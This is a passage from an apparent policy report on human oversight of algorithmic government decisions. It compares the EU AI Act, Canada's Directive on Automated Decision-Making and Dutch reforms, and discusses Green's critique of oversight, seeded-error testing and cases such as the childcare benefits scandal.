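| SCHUFA | The same | A human at a second organisation does not help if the score largely determines the outcome |
| Uber and Ola | The same | The organisation must show what its reviewers contributed |
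| Dun and Bradstreet | A detailed explanation of the result | Nothing directly |
| Dutch advice on risk selection | The need for a specific law | Officials must understand the selection and review it before serious consequences follow |
| UK general rule | Four safeguards, or a prohibition for some uses of sensitive data | The regulator's draft expects a real review of every case |
| UK intelligence services | Restrictions on entirely automated decisions | Very little, since an opportunity to intervene is enough |

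The UK rule reduces the incentive to pretend that a human took part, mainly by allowing what Article 22 prohibits. This does not make it better for citizens overall, because it leaves them to challenge mistakes themselves. The low appeal rate for Dutch traffic fines suggests that many will not.

The EU approach protects people before they complain, but only if someone checks what the reviewers do. A fine like the one against Uber would far exceed the savings in this example, but the threat of a fine does much less to deter an agency that keeps no records of its reviews and expects nobody to ask for them.

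## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Under data protection law, much depends on whether a human took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making go further by requiring organisations to put people in charge of certain systems and prepare those people for the work. The AI Act became law in 2024 and covers companies and public bodies. The Directive has been in force since 2019 and binds most Canadian federal departments.

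### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer. The main duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

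Under Article 14, which the European Commission publishes online with the amendments of July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
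4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. stop the system safely.

An official can have all these abilities and never use them. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, under which a review that catches no mistakes breaches the Act. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to the article, *Human oversight guideline*.

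The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they both accept only 4 percent. If the second person copies the first, the figure stays at 20 percent, so an investigator should check that they work separately. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, so the second check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

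### What the AI Act requires of agencies

A provider can build in a way to override the system, but only the agency can make sure that its officials feel free to use it. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Polish employment counsellors could change the algorithm's result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance or encouragement from managers. An agency whose officials worked under these conditions would struggle to show that it had met the duty.

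The agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. If the agency controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register.

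An agency must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty applies even if an official studies every case, so the agency cannot avoid it by adding a token human.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. That is a short time for comparing officials' behaviour before and after a change in caseload, so it is best for an investigator to ask the agency early to preserve the logs. The logs may also not record the official's actions, such as opening the claimant's file.

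### Systems that escape the high-risk duties

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* also states that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. A European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because Robodebt only divided a yearly income by the number of fortnights.

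The 2026 amendments list expert systems among AI technologies, so the boundary does not depend only on whether a program learns or follows written rules. The expert system in Groothuis and Svensson's welfare office might count as AI, while a benefits calculator probably would not.

A system on the Annex III list can also avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify for this exemption, the system must meet at least one of four conditions in Article 6.

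| Condition | An example in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | It sorts incoming documents by type |
| It improves the result of work that a human has completed | It corrects the grammar of an official's letter |
| It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | It points out that an official has treated two similar claims differently |
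| It performs a preparatory task | It translates a medical report |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. If a program scores each claimant's risk of fraud, its provider therefore cannot avoid the duties by arguing that an official reads the score.

For other systems, the provider makes the assessment itself, which gives it a motive to understate the tool's influence. It must document its reasons, enter the system in the EU's register and show the assessment to national authorities on request. An agency can test the provider's assessment by having officials decide some cases without the tool.

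The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these rules, with examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft for consultation in May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Its help page for the Act still refers to draft guidelines.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them six days before that date. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

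| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New system on the Annex III list, such as a benefits tool | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system whose design changes significantly after the relevant date above | When the change takes place |
| Existing system intended for public authorities, even if its design has not changed | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

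If a provider lawfully sold even one copy of a system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design as an "existing" system under the old rules. An agency could therefore buy that system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff in using AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary competence. The Commission must write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could clarify what competence is necessary in a busy office.

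### Canada's wider definition

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Adding an official to the process therefore does not exempt a system from the directive. The definition covers both systems that learn from data and systems that follow written rules.

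According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, the Directive covers a program that summarises a client's file for an official who decides eligibility. It also covers one that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined, as Canada's visa software does. It does not cover a program that only performs a calculation or applies a clear legal condition, such as a minimum age of 18.

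The Directive has large gaps in coverage. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, whose governing law exempts it. Income tax was one of the clearest cases of system-level bureaucracy in the Netherlands, yet the agency may automate it without following the Directive. The Directive also does not cover provincial programmes such as Ontario Works, or systems from before April 2020 unless the department has significantly modified them.

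### The impact assessment and its four levels

A department must complete a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when it starts designing a system and again before launch. The October 2025 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 75. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points for those measures, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the 169 possible risk points, determines the impact level.

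| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may take the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | Software or a human | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Software or a human | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

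The last two columns come from the 2023 text of the Directive. At Levels III and IV, the Directive also requires specific points in the process where a human can intervene. For training, it requires documentation at Level II, courses at Level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. From Level II upwards, qualified experts must review the system, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

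The department scores itself. Under the instructions, it should choose the option with the lowest score when it does not know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about a vendor's product may therefore get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it. An investigator should check for questions the department could not answer before relying on the level.

### Amendments, published assessments and audits

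In April 2023 the government extended the Directive to internal matters such as hiring, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). Departments also had to start publishing the assessment and the experts' findings before launching a system.

In autumn 2024, the Government of Canada asked for comments on the proposals in its fourth review of the directive (*4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). It planned to publish the new text in late spring 2025 (government wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*). The October 2025 instructions for the questionnaire use different section numbers from the 2023 text, which suggests that the amended version is in force. They still describe human involvement as increasing with the impact level. An investigator would need to check the exact requirements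 in the version that applied to the system.

Departments publish their assessments on the government's Open Government Portal. University of Toronto researchers compared the immigration department's assessment of its visa software with applicants' experiences. Departments write these assessments before launch, so they can show what a department intended but not what officials later did. The monitoring that the Directive requires after launch and the department's public reports on whether the system is effective are better evidence of that.

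Independent evidence of compliance is scarce. The office that maintains the questionnaire also oversees whether departments follow the Directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* discusses accountability, transparency and quality assurance, but it was a consultation paper that did not represent the government's official view. It is a poor substitute for an audit of whether the officials who must take final decisions actually review them.

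### One benefits tool under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency buys a program trained on 50,000 past disability benefit claims. The program uses a new claimant's health and work history to estimate whether the claim qualifies, then recommends approval or refusal. An official makes every final decision.

| Question | In an EU country | In a Canadian federal department |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply? | Yes. The tool assesses eligibility and profiles claimants, so the exemption is unavailable | Yes. The tool assists an official's judgement |
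| What must happen before launch? | The agency assesses the effects on fundamental rights, checks the register and assigns competent overseers | The department publishes its impact assessment and the experts' review |
| What must the official be able to do? | Understand, override and stop the tool | Take the final decision, if the tool is at Level III or IV |
| What does the claimant learn? | That the agency uses a high-risk system | That the decision is partly automated and, after a refusal, the reasons |
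| When do the duties start? | December 2027 for a new tool | They already apply |

The EU agency must also comply with the GDPR. If its officials simply follow the tool's recommendation, the SCHUFA ruling may bring the tool under Article 22.

In Canada, a tool's level depends on its questionnaire scores. If a tool gets 95 of 169 risk points, or 56 percent, it is at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also gets 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, it deducts 15 percent from the risk score. This lowers the score to 80.75 points, or 48 percent, and moves the tool to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the department could then let the tool refuse claims by itself.

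The measures that earn those 60 points include consultations, privacy protection and checks on data quality. They may make mistakes rarer, but they do not make it easier for a wrongly refused claimant to wait for the money. The deduction can move any tool with 87 to 99 risk points from Level III to Level II. An investigator who finds a tool with a score just below 51 percent should therefore ask for its score before the deduction.

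Small changes to the tool can change which of the two sets of rules applies. If officials replace the learned model with their own rule, such as refusing anyone who worked more than ten hours a week last year, the AI Act probably no longer covers the tool. The Directive still does, unless the statute itself contains that rule. If the tool only summarises medical files and does no profiling, an EU provider might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. The Canadian guide lists such summaries as covered. The Canadian approach is better here, because a summary that leaves out a claimant's bad days can lead to a wrong refusal even if it recommends nothing.

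### How the duties compare with Wagner's criteria

| Criterion | AI Act | Canada's Directive (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Qualification | Necessary competence and training | Training that increases with the level |
| Liability | No protection for the individual overseer | A senior official is responsible for compliance, but reviewers get no specific protection |
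| Support | Necessary support, without a definition | No separate requirement |
| Adaptation | The design and interface must allow effective oversight | The system must allow human intervention where the level requires it |
| Access to information | Overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | Staff must be able to review and explain the system |
| Agency | Authority, and the ability to override or stop the system | A human final decision at Levels III and IV |

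Both sets of rules are strongest on qualification and formal authority. Neither expressly guarantees that the official sees the claimant's whole file, and an official who cannot check the facts a program used gains little from understanding how it works. The rules also set no minimum time per case, expected override rate or share of planted test errors that officials must catch.

Fixed requirements for review time or overrides would not suit some tasks and programs. But the rules could require each agency to measure how long a full check takes and how many planted errors its officials catch, and to publish the results. Without these figures, an agency can meet most of the formal requirements even if its officials confirm refusals in ten seconds.

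The Directive covers tools that assist officials, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a token human. At Levels III and IV, however, a human must make the final decision, and quasi-automation is the easiest way for a department to appear to comply.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better-written duties of this kind would solve the problem. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's Directive, emphasised human discretion. Seven, including the original proposal for the AI Act, called for "meaningful" human involvement.

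Green argues that all three approaches assume an ability that most people lack. London police who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, which is a problem for Article 14's reliance on awareness.

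He also thinks the task itself is unreasonable. Agencies adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

His second argument is that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. When people object that a program is inaccurate or unfair, the government replies that a human will make the final decision. This weakens the objection, although the program is unchanged and the human cannot reliably correct it. If something goes wrong, managers and vendors can blame the human.

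Green's example is the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. The state's highest court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it is allowed to change a sentence, and then it has to be good enough to justify the change. Green argues that the court should have examined whether the score was good enough instead of relying on the judge.

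In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. If such a system produces 100 matches, and a careful officer keeps all four correct ones and rejects 90 of the 96 false ones, the officer still flags six innocent people along with four real suspects. The people who chose the software bear much of the responsibility for that result.

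### Justifying the tool and the oversight in advance

Green would let government agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. The agency would then have to publish the justification, and could use the tool only after democratic review and approval. Agencies could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

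The agency could test the disability tool by having comparable officials decide 600 old claims, whose correct results are known, with and without it. Suppose they get 60 wrong without the tool and 75 wrong with it. The agency could not justify this use of the tool, even if the tool alone would get only 50 wrong. It would have to redesign the officials' role or keep the tool out of their decisions.

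Canada comes closer to this than the EU, because departments must publish an assessment and an expert review before launch. But a deputy head or a committee of ministers approves the system, and the Directive does not require a trial showing that officials catch mistakes. In the EU, a public authority must describe its oversight measures when it assesses a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, but it need not prove that they work.

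### Objections to Green's proposal

Green's claim about human ability is too broad. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff could override many of its errors. European passenger-data reviewers reject most of the hits they receive, so without their review several times as many passengers would be referred to the police. Green also accepts that oversight can improve, for example if officials record their own decision before seeing the program's. This evidence weakens the case for his general pessimism but supports his demand that each agency test its own oversight arrangement.

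It is also hard to say which overrides are harmful. A judge might detain someone because of a threat to a witness, which may be a good reason that the program was not built to consider. If the person would not have committed another crime, a study that counts only new crimes will record the detention as a mistake. Such cases cannot easily explain why judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, but they are a reason to define a correct decision before measuring overrides.

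Political approval can legitimise a bad tool, just as human review can. The Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt relied on a false proposal. Under Green's scheme the public would have seen the proposal, which might have helped, but false claims are still hard to detect without the program's test results. An independent body should therefore be able to repeat the agency's tests.

Requiring proof only for new software can also keep a worse process in place. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after finding bias, and applications went back to caseworkers who had also shown bias. Green's standard avoids this problem if the agency measures its officials' unaided decisions as carefully as the software's.

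Finally, the conditions that justified approval may change. Officials who catch 80 percent of planted errors at 40 claims a day may catch far fewer if managers raise the number to 400. Approval should therefore specify the caseload at which the agency tested its officials, and the agency should repeat the test before increasing that caseload.

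## What to do when the human part is nominal

Suppose a seeded-error test shows that an agency's officials catch only 10 percent of the planted mistakes. The agency can give the officials the means to catch more, admit that the program decides and protect citizens accordingly, or put the program's designers under closer control. Each option corrects different mistakes. An official with enough time can notice that a claimant's income figure is wrong, but will probably repeat a misreading of the law that the whole agency shares.

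### Giving the official real power

Giving reviewers enough time, information and authority costs money, and the amount depends mainly on how many cases the agency sends for review. Suppose a benefits agency makes 60,000 decisions a year and the program proposes to refuse 12,000 claims. If officials review only those refusals, the agency pays for 12,000 reviews a year instead of 60,000.

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
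|---|---|---|
| Full review of every proposed refusal | 12,000 × 20 minutes | 4,000 |
| Contact with the claimant in one case out of ten | 1,200 × 45 minutes | 900 |
| Training | 4 officials × 40 hours | 160 |
| Seeded-error tests | 240 × 20 minutes | 80 |
| Total | | 5,140 |

If each official has 1,500 working hours a year, the agency needs about three and a half officials. At 40 euros an hour, they cost about 206,000 euros. Reviewing the 48,000 approvals as well would cost another 640,000.

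Suppose the program is wrong in 5 percent of its refusals, or 600 cases, and the officials catch 70 percent of these errors. They prevent 420 wrongful refusals, and preventing each one costs about 490 euros, less than two months of a 300-euro monthly benefit. Waiting for appeals would be cheaper, but if only one in ten wrongly refused people appeals, the agency corrects at most 60 of the 600 mistakes.

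The officials will also make mistakes. If they overturn 1 percent of the 11,400 correct refusals, 114 people receive a benefit they are not entitled to, which costs about 410,000 euros a year. That is twice the cost of the reviews, so the agency should test its officials with correct refusals as well as wrong ones.

This repair typically fails when an agency adds a review step without adding staff. If the existing officials have 500 spare hours a year between them, they can spend two and a half minutes on each refusal instead of 20, even though the written procedure is the same. An investigator should be suspicious if the staff budget did not change when the review began.

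### Just culture and organisational liability

Officials are unlikely to use their authority if a wrong override can damage their careers. That is a reason to adopt the "just culture" that Wagner admires in aviation, which tolerates honest mistakes but not gross negligence.

Suppose a benefits official approves a claim that the software recommended refusing, and the claimant turns out to have hidden savings. Managers should not punish the official if she read the file and made a defensible judgement. They could still discipline her for approving 200 claims without opening them, or for knowingly approving a cousin's false claim.

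Wagner thinks the organisation should more often be the one to answer for the harm. In aviation, he notes, courts increasingly concentrate on improving the whole system instead of only identifying a culprit. The organisation must therefore change the procedure that caused the harm as well as pay damages to the victim. If a badly labelled income field led to a wrongful refusal, the agency would compensate the claimant, correct the field and look for everyone else affected.

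Wagner also expects organisational liability to change how employers treat reviewers. If a human signature no longer protects the organisation, the organisation has little reason to pay a reviewer who adds nothing. It can either drop the reviewer or provide enough time and training that its process is not classified as quasi-automated.

The comparison with aviation has limits. A wrongful refusal is easier to miss than a plane crash and may stay hidden if the claimant gives up, so a benefits agency cannot rely on staff reports alone. Compensation may also put less pressure on a public agency than on a company, because taxpayers pay it. One remedy would be to take the money from the budget of the department that runs the program and require a named senior manager to report what has changed.

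### Admitting that the process is automated

Wagner wants the legal rules for full automation to cover processes in which the human barely has the time or qualifications to make an informed decision. The EDPS proposes a similar-sounding presumption of automation, but as practical advice on improving human oversight rather than an extension of those rules.

The EDPS describes how police in Durham, England, began using a program called HART in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the program. Under Wagner's proposal, a suspect would gain the protections that apply to automated decisions. The police could also follow the EDPS's advice by changing the officers' role, for example with a screen that encourages them to think critically.

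Telling people that a decision was automated works best where an official had nothing to judge. The agency with 60,000 decisions could stop asking anyone to confirm its 48,000 approvals, and each letter could state that a computer made the decision. The letter should also help the claimant check the decision. The Dutch Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also a high administrative court, recommended in 2018 that decisions explain which rules the software applied and which data came from other agencies. According to van Eck and colleagues, the Council also wanted more human reconsideration when people object to automated decisions. The government replied that agencies and courts should apply the existing principles of good administration.

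The law does not always allow an agency to fix this by calling the decisions automated. In December 2024 the Dutch interior ministry and two other ministries concluded that agencies could continue to automate decisions that leave very little room for judgement. Ministerie van BZK (2024) adds that people must be able to learn the reasons and contest the result, and that vulnerable groups may need easier access to the agency. But the general Dutch permission does not cover decisions based on profiling. If an agency finds that its officials confirm a fraud model's refusals without checking them, it must therefore ensure that they check them, get a specific law that allows the automation, or stop using the model this way.

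Admitting that decisions are automated also doesn't change them. The agency in the example would still send the 600 wrongful refusals, though it would now disclose that they were automated. This remedy is therefore suitable when mistakes are rare and the agency can reverse them quickly.

### Controlling the designers

In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis proposed several controls for agencies where designers made the choices that officials used to make. The Netherlands has since tried versions of most of them, with uneven results.

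#### Reviewing software alongside new rules

Bovens and Zouridis wanted an "informatization review" of new rules, to show in advance which policy choices carrying them out digitally would require. If a bill mentioned "serious hardship", for instance, members of parliament would learn that the software needed a definition of the term, and could write it themselves. Bovens and Zouridis also wanted agencies to describe their systems, and the links between them, in their annual reports.

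In 2018, Van Eck and colleagues went further and argued that the decision rules in software should have at least the legal status of policy rules. Dutch agencies must consider in each case whether to depart from a policy rule, so a program's result would no longer automatically be final. An outside body such as the Council of State could also be required to advise on the rules before they took effect, which would force the agency to explain its interpretation of the law.

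Parliament has been asking for something like this for years. In 2023 the Dutch Senate adopted a motion asking the government to study a new way of legislating, in which the legislature itself would write the frameworks for the code that carries out a law. The government pointed to its existing method for drafting laws with digital execution in mind. Some senators objected that this did not answer the motion (Ministerie van BZK, 2024).

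In July 2025 the government promised to carry out the study. In December it said it had not yet commissioned the study because no suitable research organisation had the capacity (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). By February 2026 two ministries were preparing a joint request for research into how parliament can control the use of algorithms in legislation and its implementation (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The government expected to respond to the results in the first half of 2027, about 25 years after the original proposal.

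#### A supervisor for public IT

Bovens and Zouridis doubted that members of parliament had enough expertise to inspect software. They suggested occasional reviews of large agencies, which could later become a regular task of the national audit office or a separate supervisor.

Van Eck and colleagues suggested a supervisor that would check whether automated decisions were lawful and took exceptional cases into account. They also suggested auditing samples of algorithms periodically and making some of the national ombudsman's recommendations binding. The Dutch data protection authority now has a directorate that coordinates supervision of algorithms, identifies problems and supports other regulators, but it is weaker than the supervisor they suggested.

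*Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a draft bill by members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, proposes a narrower duty. It would require qualitative and quantitative tests of the algorithms that government bodies use to build risk profiles. Such tests might have exposed the unequal selection in student finance earlier, but the bill would not cover an ordinary benefits calculator with a wrong rule.

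#### Hardship clauses and citizen panels

A hardship clause lets an agency depart from a rule when applying it would be unjust in a particular case. Bovens and Zouridis saw it as a remedy for software that ignores facts its designers did not expect. They also suggested a charter in which the agency guarantees that a staff member will assess a person's situation on request.

"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" proposes panels of citizens who report recurring problems so that designers can improve the system. Amsterdam's advisory council got age removed from the Smart Check model but could not stop the pilot. Before an agency launches a system, a panel without a veto should at least be able to see the test results and demand a written answer.

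A hardship clause can fail even when it is in the statute, perhaps because only a minister may apply it or because officials fear that each use will set a precedent. An investigator should ask who may use the clause, how often they did so last year and for what reasons. If nobody used it in 60,000 decisions, either the rules fit every case or, more probably, officials can't use the clause or are afraid to. If officials used it 40 times for the same reason, the designers should change the rule so that people in the same position don't each have to ask for an exception.

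#### The childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits scandal is the best-known Dutch example of a missing hardship provision. In the years before 2020, the tax administration's benefits office demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had made small mistakes or none. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

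The strict rule was the main factor in the size of the debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the office could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost 12,000 euros, the state paid 10,000, and a mother could prove she had paid only 1,500 of her 2,000 euro share. She had to repay all 10,000 euros. A proportionate calculation would have let her keep five sixths of the 11,500 euros in proven costs, leaving a debt of about 417 euros.

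The Council of State upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years, then decided in October 2019 that the law allowed a proportionate amount. The harshness therefore came from an interpretation that the agency chose and the highest court in these cases accepted. Parents who appealed before that decision had little chance of winning, even if a judge studied their case carefully.

The benefits office also had no hardship clause that allowed it to reduce such debts until Parliament added one in 2020. A clause might have helped the mother in the example much earlier, but it would have been a clumsy way to correct a rule that was unjust to so many people.

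The office used unexplained risk scores to select some applications for manual checks, which affected who came under suspicion. For a time, the model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which was one reason the data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021. The score did not determine how much a parent had to repay, and many investigations began with a childcare provider instead of a score.

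Officials made matters worse in ways unrelated to software. In 2014 they stopped payments to around 300 parents who used the same childminding agency, before properly checking each family. The office also labelled many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan. In 2017 one of its legal advisers warned that the office had acted wrongly towards the parents in the 2014 case and should compensate them, but it did not follow her advice.

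Officials had real influence and often used it against parents, so calling the scandal a case of quasi-automation would be misleading. More time for each file might have prevented some false accusations, but it would not have helped a parent whose official believed, with the court's support, that a missing 500 euros meant losing the whole benefit.

Reform has been slow. A bill to strengthen the safeguards in general administrative law went out for consultation in 2024. In June 2026 the interior minister told parliament that the government would revise important parts of it and introduce it in stages, because agencies could not carry out the original plans (Heerma, 2026). Reform has moved faster in social security, where the lower house passed a bill on 2 July 2026 that is meant to allow more fitting enforcement (Eerste Kamer, *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, 2026).

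#### Public access to decision rules

Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to put their electronic forms, decision trees and checklists on the internet. Citizens could then check the decisions made about them, and designers would know that they might have to defend their choices.

The courts gave people part of this access in a case about permits for six farms and AERIUS, the program for calculating nitrogen pollution. Regulations required officials to use the program, so they could not choose another method (Raad van State, *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2*, 2017). A project generally needed no permit if it added at most 1 mol (a chemical unit of quantity) of nitrogen per hectare a year to a protected area. If the program calculated 0.9 mol for a new barn, the farmer was below the limit, but would have needed a permit if the program's designers had assumed 20 percent higher emissions, because the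 result would have been 1.08 mol.

The Council of State found the permit decisions defective because the authorities had not explained the disputed choices well enough. In 2018 the Supreme Court added that a citizen who cannot check such a program is at an unfair disadvantage in court.

A technical review of AERIUS shows why disclosure has to cover assumptions as well as code. RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, found that the program worked correctly, but it found no justification for several policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than in other policy work.

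The ruling mainly helps people who are already contesting a decision. For everyone else, the Netherlands has a public algorithm register, in which government organisations describe the algorithms they use. The organisations are responsible for identifying which algorithms belong in it. According to the interior ministry's July letter (Ministerie van BZK, 2025), the ministry was still touring the regions in 2025 to encourage organisations to register their algorithms, and a respondent to a public consultation wanted registration to be compulsory for all algorithms used in decisions. The ministry praised the documents that explain how municipalities value property as a good model for other agencies.

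A register entry can be accurate and still leave out the decisive rule. An entry for Robodebt could accurately have stated that the program compared people's declared income with tax data, without mentioning that it averaged a yearly figure over fortnights. A good test is whether a reader could use the entry to calculate the result for an invented person. For a risk score, the entry should at least state what the score predicts, the kinds of data it uses, the threshold and what happens to people above it.

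Academics have proposed that general administrative law require agencies to explain, in understandable language, which data and decision rules they used. In July 2025 the cabinet agreed that more transparency was necessary, but wanted to investigate what citizens need and what agencies can manage. It left these proposals out of the bill that Heerma is now revising. In 2018 a minister had objected that publishing decision rules would create extra work and add little transparency. That objection is reasonable for thousands of lines of code, but much less so for a one-page explanation with a worked example.

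### Which repair fits which decision

| Kind of decision | Example | Main repair | What the agency needs to make it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A change in child benefit when a child turns six | Admit that the software decides | Tests with known answers, and a quick way to correct wrong data |
| Contested | A repayment demand that depends on a disputed document or definition | Give an official power to depart from the program's result | The full file, the published rule and a usable hardship clause |
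| High-stakes | Detention, or the loss of a family's only income | Have an official review the case before the decision takes effect | Enough staff, and test results showing that they catch serious mistakes |

Control over the designers belongs in all three rows, because even an excellent reviewer corrects only the cases that reach them. If an official accepts an objection for a reason that applies to 800 other people, someone must change the software and reopen those people's cases.

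An agency should judge the stakes by the total effect on a person rather than the amount in a single letter. The Dutch moped owners who were repeatedly fined for lacking insurance ended up with enormous debts, although each fine was a routine decision. A program could count the fines and send the case to an official after the second, with payment suspended until the official has looked at it.

If an agency cannot afford a real review of high-stakes decisions, it should not let the program propose them. Green's demand for evidence before an agency launches a tool is most useful for such decisions, because a person who has spent a month in detention cannot get that month back. For small routine payments, the same testing could cost more than the mistakes, and the agency would do better to spend the money on staff to answer the phone.
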